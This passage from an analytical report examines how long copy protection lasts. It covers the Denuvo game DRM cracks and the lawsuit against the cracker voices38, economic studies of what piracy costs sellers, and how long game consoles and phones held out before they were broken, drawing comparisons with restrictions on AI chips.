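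The pirates themselves worried about the security of the bypasses. An administrator of the forum where most of the releases appeared wrote that a serious flaw could give an attacker "maximum and undetectable access", even if the user trusted the authors. FitGirl, who distributes compressed copies of pirated games to a very large audience, at first refused to carry bypasses, saying no game was worth the potential damage. FitGirl relented when a later version no longer required users to turn off Secure Boot, which stops untrusted software from loading when a computer starts. Each bypass then carried a warning and a promise to replace the bypass once a crack existed. When TorrentFreak looked into the matter at the end of March, nobody had reported a major incident.

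By late April the method required users to turn off fewer protections, and for less time, but PCGamesN and Tom's Hardware both pointed out that it still wasn't safe. The bypass was also less stable on Intel processors, and Denuvo still ran inside the game, so any slowdown it caused remained. In one tester's comparison, the cracked version of Resident Evil Requiem ran about 5% faster than the bypassed one and used 1.5 to 2 gigabytes less graphics memory, though Tom's Hardware cautioned that this was a single test.

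These risks are why a market for cracks survived after every game had a bypass. They also gave Denuvo some unplanned protection, since cautious players still had to wait for a crack from voices38 or buy the game. No public figures show how many waited or bought. The risks would matter more to a company running AI chips, because it would be installing unknown software beneath the operating system of a machine that holds its most valuable data.

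### Updates and 14-day checks

Irdeto responded on 31 March 2026, when its head of communications, Daniel Butschek, told TorrentFreak that the company was already working on updated versions for the affected games and that these would not slow the games down. He also ruled out moving Denuvo beneath Windows, where the attackers were working. There were good reasons for that, since Irdeto's paying customers would then have run the same kind of deep software that it was warning pirates about.

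The updates had some effect at first. TechSpot reported that the Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection seemed to have harder protection and took DenuvOwO a few days to defeat, compared with hours for other games. A few weeks later, Pragmata's protection failed before the game was released.

Online checks were the stronger measure. In late April, Denuvo and the publisher 2K Games reportedly began requiring NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns to contact Denuvo's server every 14 days, in addition to the activation at first launch. According to Tom's Hardware, the bypass did not work against this check and only a full crack would. The design moves part of the trusted component back to the seller and resembles the expiring licences that some researchers have proposed for AI chips.

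Customers could lose access to a game they had bought if their connection or Denuvo's servers failed. FitGirl had suggested in March that Irdeto might turn to daily checks, but thought these would annoy legitimate players and might also be circumvented. There is little sign that other publishers rushed to copy 2K. Fourteen days is enough time to play most of a single-player game, so a check at that interval protects early sales only if pirates cannot start the game at all.

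Some publishers removed Denuvo after their games were cracked. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reported that IO Interactive added Denuvo to 007 First Light days before its release in late May 2026, after preorders had opened. Two months later, voices38 cracked the game, and IO Interactive then removed Denuvo from the Steam version without explanation. Capcom kept Denuvo in Resident Evil Requiem after that game was cracked, according to Notebookcheck.

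### The suit against voices38

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 in a federal court in California. The complaint covers 26 games, from FIFA 20 to Resident Evil Requiem. Van der Sar believes this is the first time the company has sued a cracker in an American court (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Denuvo owns no copyright in the games, so it can't sue for piracy as their publishers could. It relies instead on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumvention. The act lets anyone harmed by a circumvention sue, and Denuvo argues that the cracks damage its business of selling protection.

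Denuvo is unlikely to be suing for the money. If the court counted one act of circumvention per game, statutory damages would be at most $65,000, although Denuvo could claim its actual losses instead or argue for a higher count. It also wants an injunction covering "any past, present, or future video game". Van der Sar notes that even a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant never appears, would make it easier to get accounts and download links removed. The list of games was already out of date when Denuvo filed it, because voices38 had by then also cracked Persona 3 Reload and Star Wars Outlaws.

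DenuvOwO was the first to stop, though the complaint did not name it as a defendant. On 27 September CrackWatch announced that the group had disbanded because of the suit. The news comes from a member's messages relayed by others, and Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, treats it as credible. The group had released bypasses for more than 60 games, and its departure did not restore the protection on any of them. Sobiraj also reported that another group, RUNE, could by then defeat Denuvo even when combined with VMProtect.

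voices38 reacted differently, writing on Reddit: "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal." VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) carried the reply four days after the filing. After a few quiet weeks, new cracks appeared in October, starting with Atomfall, and Phantom Blade Zero followed in November.

Denuvo does not know whom it is suing, so it asked the court to let it demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam. The court found its first request too broad. On 16 October the judge approved nine categories of data instead of the 46 Denuvo had wanted, according to *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026).

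Denuvo's requests for records identifying the cracker voices38 produced little. Discord had no email address, phone number or internet address on file. Reddit raised eleven objections and handed over nothing. Valve produced records for seven accounts with seven different email addresses, and their billing and login data pointed to countries including Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Someone had changed the name on one account to "[deleted]" on the day the court approved the requests. All this comes from Denuvo's own filing, which Van der Sar summarises in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. The company now wants to pursue email providers, internet providers and cryptocurrency payments, several of them abroad. Sobiraj (2026) reports in *Denuvo versus voices38* that it has requested an extension to 15 March 2027, and expects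 the search to fail.

The games industry has also sought help from the US government. In October the Entertainment Software Association, at least nine of whose members use Denuvo, asked the US Trade Representative to put voices38 on its annual list of notorious piracy markets, although voices38 runs no website. The association argued that each crack opens "an entire downstream market", since distributors have no working copy to offer until someone makes one. Van der Sar points out in *Game Industry Asks U.S. to Flag Denuvo Cracker 'voices38'* that FitGirl has been on the list for two years without much effect. FitGirl's site still had 41.77 million visits in August 2026.

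The association is probably right that a handful of people supply cracks to almost everyone else, and the years after 2020 suggest that stopping one of them can delay cracks considerably. The raid on Voksi and the end of DenuvOwO both show that legal pressure can stop attackers whom Denuvo's engineers could not. But it worked on people whom the police could find, or who feared that Denuvo would find them. Eleven weeks of litigation had failed to identify a careful anonymous opponent with accounts in several countries, and new cracks continued to appear.

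## What a crack costs the seller: studies of piracy and copy protection

For years, the most prominent estimates of what a few weeks of protection are worth to a publisher came from Denuvo. In 2018 its managing director, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, warned publishers of "potentially huge revenue losses" if a game was cracked within 14 days of release (TorrentFreak, 2018). Many players believed that pirates would never have paid. Economists have since tried to measure how piracy and copy protection affect sales of games, music and films, and their findings look contradictory. An early crack seems to cost a big PC game about a fifth of its revenue, yet record labels sold more music after they gave up DRM.

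### Eighty-six Denuvo games

The figure for games comes from a study by William Volckmann, an economist and mathematician at the University of North Carolina's Institute for Private Capital. *Entertainment Computing* published it online in 2024 and in print in 2025. The study covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*.

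Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann inferred sales from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of active players, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He needed only relative changes, so he didn't have to know what share of buyers write reviews, as long as that share stayed the same after a crack. For example, if one buyer in fifty writes a review both before and after a crack, a 19% fall in reviews means a 19% fall in sales.

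It was harder to estimate what a cracked game would have sold if it had stayed protected. Comparing cracked games with uncracked ones would mislead if crackers went for the best games first, because the cracked games would then sell well for reasons unrelated to piracy. According to TechSpot, Volckmann addressed this by using the randomness in when crackers succeed. If luck largely decides whether a game is cracked in its second week or its twentieth, the games still protected in a given week show roughly how the cracked ones would have sold without the crack. Economists call this a natural experiment because chance assigns the games to groups, much as a researcher would in a trial.

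The method depends on the timing of cracks being close to random. Volckmann checked this and found that price, user ratings, popularity and genre didn't predict how soon a game was cracked. According to TechSpot, this finding is limited to games that some group wanted to crack. A game that nobody attacks may stay protected because few people want it, in which case its long survival is little evidence of how well Denuvo works.

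While a crack was available, a game earned about 19% less each week than it otherwise would have. Since games earn most of their money early, the total loss depends on when the crack appears. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) puts the loss over a game's whole life at about 20% for a crack in the release week, 5% for one after six weeks and almost nothing for one after twelve. Mein-MMO's *20 Percent* reports a faster decline, with a minimal loss after 28 days, but agrees on the figures for the release week and for twelve weeks.

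Mein-MMO reports that about three quarters of the games were still uncracked after seven weeks, half after five months, and a quarter after a little over a year. In a group of 86, about 21 games were cracked in the first seven weeks and about as many stayed uncracked for more than a year. The median survival time of five months is far longer than a list of famous cracks would suggest, because the study also counts the games that held out.

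TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15% of total revenue on average, and heise online gives a median of 20%. The heise online article describes both figures as revenue lost to piracy, but that can't be right for the median, since half the games went five months without a crack and so lost almost nothing. The median is higher than the mean because the typical game went uncracked past its twelfth week and kept the full 20%, while a minority that were cracked early lowered the average. The five-point difference is roughly the share of revenue that cracks cost these games despite the protection.

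Volckmann concluded that publishers have "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly*. He advised removing it after about three months, which costs almost nothing and might win over customers who strongly dislike DRM.

### Objections to the 20% figure

The most obvious weakness is that Volckmann used reviews as a stand-in for sales because, as he acknowledged, sales data were missing. The method works only if the ratio of reviews to purchases stays fairly steady. That ratio could drift as a game ages, since people who buy in a sale six months later may review less often than eager early buyers, and they also pay less.

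Readers who discussed the paper online also objected that very few games were cracked in their first days, so the estimate for the release week is partly an extrapolation from games cracked later. This is a fair point, but it makes little difference to the total if a crack takes about 19% of revenue in every week that it is available, because a game cracked from the start would then lose about 19% overall, close to the headline 20%. The estimate does assume that a crack does the same proportional damage in week one as in week ten. The 20% figure is too high if launch buyers are keener than later buyers and less tempted by a free copy, and too low if they are so eager to play at once that they are more likely to pirate the game.

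A more basic limit is that all 86 games in the sample carried Denuvo. Volckmann measured what a publisher gains when Denuvo holds rather than fails, but not what it gains by using Denuvo at all, because customers who refuse to buy protected games are missing from the sales of every game. Some evidence suggests that Denuvo puts players off. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Zike Cao found that Denuvo protection leads to significantly lower user ratings on Metacritic. Cao's title, *Revenge after 'Freebies' Are Gone?*, suggests that some of the low scores may come from people who had hoped to play for free. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lower sales, and PCGamesN's *Why are PC developers removing Denuvo from their games?* argues that the players who object are a vocal minority who would rarely cost a publisher much.

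The data also stop at the end of 2022, before voices38's run of cracks and the hypervisor bypass. Crackers now defeat some games on the day of release, so average protection in 2026 must be worth less than 15%. How much less depends on how many would-be buyers accept a bypass that requires them to weaken their computer's security. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for games released in 2025 and 2026.

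### When the record labels dropped DRM

Four companies, EMI, Sony, Universal and Warner, controlled over 80% of the music market in the 2000s. They required online shops such as Apple's iTunes Music Store to sell their songs with DRM. Someone who bought a song there in 2003 could put it on any iPod in the household but had more trouble moving it to other computers. EMI removed DRM from its whole catalogue in 2007, and the other three had done the same by 2009.

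Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used the two-year gap to compare how EMI's sales changed after 2007 with how the other labels' sales of similar albums changed over the same months. The data were monthly sales for 5,864 albums by 634 artists from 1992 to 2011. Anything that affected all music, such as a recession or a new iPod, would show up in both groups and cancel out. This method, called difference-in-differences, fails if sales of EMI's albums were already following a different trend, but Zhang found no sign that they were.

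Zhang found that removing DRM raised digital sales by 10%. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30%, while the top sellers gained nothing. Zhang's explanation is that people discover obscure music by sharing it, whereas everyone has already heard the hits on the radio. To test this, Zhang looked at artists who had recorded for more than one label before 2007, such as Al Green, whose albums came out on both EMI and Universal. Dropping DRM on the EMI albums did not make the Universal albums any more useful to a buyer. But sales of these artists' lesser-known albums on other labels rose too, as they would if listeners were finding the artist through shared EMI songs. Genres that people pirated less, such as jazz and classical, also gained more than hip hop and R&B.

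The result for top sellers may matter more for judging copy protection, because these albums had the most to lose from piracy and removing the protection didn't measurably hurt them.

Sinha, Machado and Sellman reached a similar conclusion from consumers' preferences in *Don't think twice, it's all right* (2010). They found that selling music without DRM would raise both the demand for legal copies and the price people were willing to pay. They also thought the labels would do better by charging less than they did at the time.

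*Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, by Vernik, Purohit and Desai, presents a mathematical model of consumers who choose between a CD, a legal download and a pirated copy. In the model, DRM makes the legal download worse without affecting the pirated one. When a label removes DRM, downloads compete harder with CDs, prices for both fall, and some people who had been pirating start to buy. Removing DRM can therefore reduce piracy, but it can also reduce the label's profits, because the lower prices apply to customers who would have paid more.

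Zhang's findings and Volckmann's can be reconciled because the labels sold the same songs on unencrypted CDs. Anyone with a computer could copy a CD, so every song was already on the file-sharing networks, and DRM on legal downloads prevented almost no piracy. It inconvenienced buyers and barely benefited sellers, so removing it could only help. By contrast, when a Denuvo game was uncracked, pirates had no other copy to use. Where an unprotected copy did exist, as when Bethesda sold one of Rage 2 in its own shop, Denuvo prevented as little piracy as the labels' DRM.

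### The European Commission's study

Volckmann and Zhang studied what happens when protection fails or is removed. The European Commission commissioned a broader study of whether piracy displaces legal sales at all. Its contract with the Dutch consultancy Ecorys was worth €369,871, according to CopyBuzz's *EC Diagnosed with © ‘Ostrich Syndrome’*. In September and October 2014, Ecorys surveyed almost 30,000 people in Britain, Germany, France, Spain, Poland and Sweden about music, films, books and games.

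The resulting report, *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015), reached the Commission in May 2015 but did not become public until September 2017, when Julia Reda, the only Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, released it after a freedom-of-information request. In *EU paid for a report that concluded piracy isn’t harmful* (2017), The Next Web accused the Commission of trying to hide the findings.

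The key measure is the displacement rate, the number of legal purchases or viewings lost for every hundred illegal ones. In general, the results of a European Commission report "do not show robust statistical evidence of displacement of sales". The report added that this doesn't prove piracy has no effect, only that the analysis couldn't reliably detect one. Recent top films were an exception, with a displacement rate of 40%. For games, piracy apparently increased sales, according to MCV's *Piracy doesn't harm game sales, says EU Commission report*.

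The games industry rejected this. Video Games Europe's *European copyright infringements study lacks understanding of industry sales and economics* called the conclusion counterintuitive and complained that Ecorys had applied one method to industries with very different business models. The trade body had an interest in rejecting the conclusion, but surveys do have a problem here. Someone who loves games is likely to buy many and pirate many, so piracy and purchases can rise together even if each pirated game replaces a sale. A survey has to separate the effect of piracy from the effect of enthusiasm, using what people admit to. Only 18% said they had illegally downloaded or streamed games, although 51% of adults and 72% of minors had done so with some kind of content.

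Volckmann's evidence on games is stronger, because a crack arrives on a particular date and his comparison doesn't depend on honest answers. But it covers only big releases with Denuvo in their first weeks, while the Commission's survey covered games of every kind and age. Van der Ende and colleagues found clear displacement only for recent hit films, which have the same sales pattern as Volckmann's games. Piracy can displace many sales of new works but very few of old ones, so an average over both may show no effect.

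Most of the wider literature finds that piracy does some harm. In a review for the US Patent and Trademark Office, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2020) counted 29 of 33 peer-reviewed papers that found harm to legal sales, though the count doesn't show how large the harm was. Exceptions continue to appear, including a study by Wendy Bradley of Southern Methodist University and co-authors, which found that piracy raised box-office demand for some films, depending on the kind of film and where people like to watch it (described in SMU's *Spectacular*, 2024).

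### What a delay is worth

These results explain why a publisher might sensibly pay for a restriction that everyone expects to fail. Let *d* be the share of each week's revenue that a working crack takes away, and *S* the share of a product's lifetime revenue that comes in before the crack appears. Protection that holds until then saves

*d* × *S*

of lifetime revenue. The length of the delay matters only through *S*, so a few weeks can be worth nearly as much as permanent protection if nearly all the sales fall in those weeks.

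Volckmann's figures imply that *d* is about 20%. A crack after six weeks costs 5%, so the protection has already saved 15% and *S* is about three quarters by then. If sales decline exponentially, as Princeton's model of Blu-ray protection assumed, the time constant is a little over four weeks. The Princeton post had guessed a time constant of months for films. By contrast, a product that brought in the same amount every week for five years would have earned less than 5% of its total by the end of week twelve, so a restriction that fell then would have been almost worthless.

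The price of Denuvo was guesswork until PCGamesN found it listed on Amazon's cloud marketplace at $25,000 a month plus $0.50 for each activation. A game that would sell a million copies at $50 if nobody could pirate it would bring in $50 million. Three months of Denuvo would cost $75,000 in monthly fees and, if every copy is activated once in that time, $500,000 in activation fees. The total of $575,000 is a little over 1% of that revenue.

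| When a crack appears | Revenue lost to piracy | Revenue Denuvo saved | Gain after Denuvo's fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | $10 million | None | –$0.6 million |
| After six weeks | $2.5 million | $7.5 million | $6.9 million |
| After twelve weeks or never | About zero | $10 million | $9.4 million |

The fees come to just under 6% of the $10 million that perfect protection would save, so to cover them Denuvo has to hold only until the game has earned that share of its lifetime revenue. With a time constant of just over four weeks, this takes about two days. The reader of Bruce Schneier's blog who in 2017 called a single day of protection commercially useless was therefore about right, but a second day would have roughly covered the fees. In the fourth month the publisher would pay another $25,000 to protect almost no revenue.

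The result is different for small games. A game that sells 20,000 copies at $20 earns $400,000, so Denuvo could save at most $80,000. Three months of Denuvo would cost $85,000 at list price, so the publisher would lose money on the protection even if it were never cracked.

Publishers seem to make similar calculations. PCGamesN notes that Square Enix removed Denuvo from Final Fantasy 16, Visions of Mana and its remake of the first two Dragon Quest games within six months of release. It waited ten years with Just Cause 3, perhaps because of an older contract. A leaked 2020 agreement for Crysis Remastered had a higher flat fee but much lower monthly fees afterwards, which would have made it cheaper to leave the software in place.

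Volckmann's estimate of near-zero loss after twelve weeks is an average over 86 games, and it can mislead a publisher whose game sells slowly and steadily, who may have good reason to pay for Denuvo for longer. Capcom kept Denuvo in Resident Evil Village for two years. Sales passed three million within a week of release and six million within a year, and had reached about eight million when Capcom removed Denuvo. About a quarter of the copies were therefore sold in the second year, probably at lower prices, and the totals probably include consoles.

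### Lost sales and unauthorised use

All these studies measure sellers' revenue. A government that restricts a product to keep a capability from someone wants to know how many unauthorized people use it, and the two measures can differ widely. At a displacement rate of 40%, a hundred illegal viewings of a new film cost the studio forty sales, because the other sixty viewers would never have paid. If the restriction were meant to stop people from seeing the film, all hundred viewings would count as failures.

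A crack in the fourth month costs a publisher almost nothing, even though anyone can play the game for free from then on. A government that limits an AI chip can still gain from delaying a crack, but the gain depends on what the excluded user would have done with the chip in the meantime, which sales figures don't measure.

Publishers can also benefit from copy protection that fails for some games or customers. If Denuvo fails on one game and holds on the next, the publisher still comes out ahead, and a crack that loses it 20% of its buyers leaves it with the other 80%. But a rule meant to keep a capability from one well-funded organisation can fail completely even if every other owner obeys it. In Zhang's music study, EMI gained when its less popular albums spread from listener to listener without permission, whereas a restriction on a dangerous capability is meant to prevent unauthorised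 spread.

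## Game consoles and phones: from one day to twelve years

A console maker needs its protection to last much longer than the three months after which a game publisher can let its own lapse, because it often sells the machine for less than it costs to build and earns the money back on games over many years. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), which summarises a Microsoft engineer's talk, piracy can threaten a console maker's existence, as it did Sega's.

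To protect that income, console makers allow their machines to run only programs that carry the maker's digital signature. Locked phones have the same restriction. The maker designs the whole console around this signature check, which sits in the firmware and processor, below the layer Denuvo occupies. The check blocks all unsigned programs, including homebrew, which is software that hobbyists write themselves.

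### Thirteen devices

Michael Steil, a member of a project to run Linux on Microsoft's first Xbox, presented his list of break times in 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference in Germany. He updated it in 2010 on his blog, and that December he presented the update during *Console Hacking 2010*, a talk by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010). They belonged to fail0verflow, a group that breaks consoles to run its own software on them. Their slides and Steil's blog give the same times, which the table below lists from shortest to longest.

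| Device | Year | Protection | Time to first break | Motive, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 1 day | Homebrew |
| iPhone | 2007 | Signed and encrypted start-up and programs | 11 days | Homebrew, use on other phone networks |
| Apple TV | 2007 | Signed start-up | 2 weeks | Linux |
| Nintendo Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
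| Sony PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
| dbox2 (pay-TV receiver) | 2000 | Signed operating system | 3 months | Linux |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| Nintendo GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
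| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor core | 4 years | Piracy, homebrew |
| iPod | 2001 | Simple integrity check | Under 12 months | Linux |
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Not given | Not given | Piracy |

The fuses are parts of the processor that some updates change permanently, so that the owner can't return to an older version.

Eleven of the thirteen devices have a definite time, and their median is three months, the dbox2's figure. Adding the Xbox One, which lasted 148 months, raises the median only to three and a half months, halfway between the dbox2 and the first Xbox. It raises the mean from about eight months to nearly twenty. Neither average is much help in predicting how long the next device will last, since the Xbox One lasted about 4,500 times as long as the iPad.

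The two best-protected consoles of 2005 and 2006 are near the bottom of the table, which fits the link Steil saw between strong security and long survival. But the iPhone had more protection than the GameCube on paper, and it was broken in 11 days, while the GameCube lasted 12 months. Steil thought later devices were broken faster because more people wanted to break them. The iPad ran the iPhone's operating system, so people who had spent three years breaking the iPhone had already done most of the work needed to break the iPad.

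Hackers also broke into Apple's devices through software. A reader of Steil's 2010 post *Playstation 3 Hacking* pointed out that every iPhone hack except the first had required no work on the hardware, so it took almost no effort to repeat on another phone. By 2010 Apple also had an official app store, but it carried only apps Apple approved, so hobbyists still had a reason to attack the devices.

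### Why the list is not a fair sample

Steil, whose slogan was "Linux is inevitable", compiled the list to support his claim that no popular system locked to approved software had ever escaped being broken. A list made for that purpose favors devices that were broken, although Steil did include the PlayStation 3 while it was still unbroken. Every entry is a product that hobbyists wanted badly enough to attack. The list omits locked devices that nobody tried to break, and because the claim covers only popular systems, an unpopular device that stays locked doesn't count against it. These omissions make survival times look shorter than they are for locked devices in general.

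The survival times look longer because Steil timed only the breaks that let owners run their own software, leaving out those that only let them play copied games. People modified the Xbox 360's disc drive to play copies in 2006, before the break listed in the table. One commenter on Steil's post, apparently the Felix Domke who broke the Xbox 360, conceded that Steil had ignored the drive and suggested adding a row for it.

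The Wii has the same gap. According to the transcript of fail0verflow's talk *Console Hacking 2010* (Chaos Communication Congress, 2010), add-on chips let Wii owners play pirated games practically from the beginning. The speaker said the group could have marked the whole Xbox 360 as broken because of its drive, but "we don't care about piracy". Nintendo and Microsoft did care, so by their measure the protections failed earlier than the group's dates.

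The entries also describe different kinds of event. One commenter objected to Steil's comparison because the first Xbox lost its protection for good, whereas the flaw hobbyists had found in the Xbox 360 was one Microsoft could repair. Other readers pointed out the absence of Sega's Dreamcast, which some of them remembered as playing copied discs without modification. Three months fairly summarizes how long hobbyists took to get their own programs running on devices they liked, but it is a poor estimate of anything broader.

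### The PlayStation 3 and Linux

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 from November 2006 with an option called Other OS, which let owners install Linux, and sponsored a version of Linux for it. A hypervisor blocked Linux from using some of the hardware, including the 3D graphics. Some users found a way around the graphics limit, and Sony closed it with an update, but fail0verflow recalled that even then nobody tried to break the console.

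In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer model without Other OS. Sony said it did this to save money, but fail0verflow dismissed that explanation because Linux ran on the slim model without major changes. One of Steil's readers, who had thought of the PlayStation 3 as a cheap part for a home supercomputer, suggested that Sony removed Other OS because it sold the console at a low price and expected to profit from games, which people buying it for computing hardly needed.

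George Hotz, an American hobbyist, demonstrated a partial break in January 2010. In April Sony removed Other OS from the older consoles too, through a firmware update. Owners who refused the update lost all online features. Some owners brought a class action in the United States, and Amazon reportedly gave a few buyers partial refunds, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*.

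An Australian company's plug-in device defeated the console's restrictions in August 2010, but Sony soon blocked it with another update. That update gave little protection after 29 December, when fail0verflow told the Congress about a mistake in Sony's use of cryptography that exposed the whole console. The console had most of the defences the group knew of on any machine, but this one mistake made them nearly useless. GamesIndustry.biz expected the mistake to be almost impossible for Sony to fix, because a proper overhaul would have stopped existing games from working.

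The PlayStation 3's security was defeated in August, three years and nine months after the console's release, eleven months after the slim model came out, and four months after the update that removed Linux from older consoles. In his talk, Steil counted from the slim model, rounded to 12 months, and noted that the Xbox 360 had lasted equally long with similar security. He claimed on his blog that the PlayStation 3 would have been the first system nobody broke if Sony had kept Linux.

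Measuring the PS3's survival from 2009 instead of from its launch assumes that nobody serious had tried to break it earlier. The main evidence is the word of fail0verflow, who were in a good position to know and said they attacked the console because Sony had removed Linux. Hotz's timing fits that motive less well. Hotz used Other OS in an attack that came before Sony removed it from the older consoles, so some readers denied that the removal had motivated the work. Others replied that Hotz had begun after the release of the slim model, which lacked Other OS, and might have been looking for a way into it.

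Pirates are a bigger problem for Steil's argument. Other OS couldn't play copied games, so they had every reason to attack the console from 2006, yet they failed for nearly four years. Readers also argued that the Australian company must have needed many months to develop its device, which loaded copied games and, as far as they knew, did not bring Linux back. Removing Linux very probably shortened the PlayStation 3's life, but one console isn't enough evidence to estimate by how much.

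### Homebrew or piracy

Several years earlier, Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* had described how the two motives interact. Microsoft used a single security system in the first Xbox to keep out Linux, homebrew and copied games. This left it with fewer points to defend, but also meant "3 times more attackers" working on the same system. Hobbyists who only wanted to run Linux opened the way for pirates, who might not have broken it by themselves.

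Readers who objected to this account said that the people who wrote "Linux" breaks also belonged to groups that release pirated games. They said some of those breaks contained code for bypassing anti-piracy checks that no homebrew program would ever encounter, and that pirated games for some consoles had appeared a few weeks before the supposedly innocent break. One reader wrote that a team developing a $150 add-on chip can hardly expect hobbyists to pay for it.

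The commenter, possibly Domke, replied that a company has little reason to invest in breaking a device until someone has shown it can be done, because finding a break takes luck and nobody can know in advance what it will cost. After that, he argued, the commercial case is clear. He granted that pay television might be different, and asked for one good example of a console or gadget that was first broken by a well-funded team.

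The two sides were partly describing different events. Hobbyists made most of the first breaks that opened a device fully, while demand for copied games did much to spread them. Steil's list can't show which motive usually came first, because it leaves out breaks that served only piracy. It does support the narrower conclusion that where pirates depend on hobbyists' discoveries, a maker can delay both groups by giving hobbyists what they want.

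### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013. According to Microsoft, Tony Chen had led the development of its security since 2011. Chen explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019), saying that every console since the first Atari had ended up playing pirated games and that the Xbox One was meant to be the first that didn't.

Security engineers usually protect a computer's owner from outsiders, but a console's likely attacker is its owner, who can open the case, replace parts and read the data passing between them. Chen's team therefore trusted only the main processor, which Microsoft designed with AMD, and treated anything the processor read from a disc, the hard drive or even memory as possibly forged.

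According to 3mdeb's account of the talk, the team also wanted a hack to cost its user more than the price of ten games, or about $600. In the cost formula *F*/*N* + *c*, Microsoft was trying to keep *c*, the cost of applying a break to one more console, above what most owners would save by using it. It accepted that someone with thousands of dollars of chip-industry equipment would get in.

Microsoft could replace all of the Xbox One's software except one small piece of start-up code, which was fixed in the processor at the factory. The abstract of a conference talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), describes separate protection for each layer and keys that change between versions, so that breaking one version doesn't help with later ones.

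Markus Gaasedelen, the security researcher who gave that talk, had defeated that piece. His demonstration in March 2026, 148 months after the console's release, was the first public break of the whole machine. The break gives control of every layer, including the ability to decrypt games, and Microsoft can't fix consoles it has already sold.

The practical effect is small. The owner has to open the console and solder parts to it, and the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not the later One S and One X. TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) predicted that it would be more useful to people preserving old software than to pirates. The console's protection was broken for the first time but was far from generally defeated, which is roughly the outcome Microsoft's price target was meant to produce.

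The Xbox One's survival time falls from 148 months to less than eleven years if an earlier, partial break counts as the first. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* reported this software break, by Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt. It gave owners of the Xbox One and its successors control of the part of the system that runs apps, but didn't allow piracy. By mid-August 2024 Microsoft had repaired the flaw and withdrawn the app involved, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

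The other reason comes from Chen's talk. 3mdeb reports that Chen described a group that bought several consoles, examined the chip in a laboratory and eventually got past its security. 3mdeb's short summary doesn't identify the group. If the summary is accurate, a well-equipped team had succeeded by October 2019, more than six years before the first public break.

### Strong design or weak demand

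Many people think the Xbox One went unhacked for 12 years because hardly anyone had a reason to attack it. The PlayStation 4 outsold it two to one, according to Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026). Commenters on Hacker News added that its games were available on PC, where they were easier to pirate.

Microsoft had also given hobbyists a way to run their own software. On 30 March 2016 it announced Developer Mode, which allows this on any shop-bought Xbox, as SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016) reported from the company's conference. It costs $20, and people have used it mostly for homebrew and for emulators, programs that run games made for older machines. A console in Developer Mode can't run its normal games, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. Developer Mode therefore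 helps hobbyists without helping pirates, two groups that Steil said Microsoft had driven together on the first Xbox.

Developer Mode can't explain why the Xbox One went unhacked for its first two years, because it arrived 28 months after the console did. By then the Xbox One had already outlasted every dated device in Steil's table except the PlayStation 3. The PlayStation 4, which came out the same month and also had no outlet for hobbyists, was hacked at the end of 2015. The Xbox One's design or its weaker sales could explain those first two years. For the ten years after 2016, nobody can separate the effects of design, sales and Developer Mode.

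Developer Mode also came close to testing Steil's claim that a console open to its owners' software would never be broken. The Xbox One lasted another ten years before Gaasedelen, who wanted neither Linux nor free games, broke its security. A maker can remove some motives for hacking with a $20 option, but not the appeal of being first. Gaasedelen described the project as taking on a task "that many wrote off as impossible", according to Pure Xbox (2026). OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever* (2026) suggested that Microsoft had provoked hackers by praising the console's security.

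### Consoles since 2013 and what updates can repair

The protections on the other consoles of the period lasted one to two years. Each time in the table runs to the first significant public break, and none of these breaks worked on every console of its type.

| Console | Released | First break | Survival time to first break | Consoles affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | 25 months | Those with old firmware |
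| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 148 months | 2013 model, with physical work on each |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months | Those made before Nintendo revised the processor |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | 23 months | Those with old firmware |

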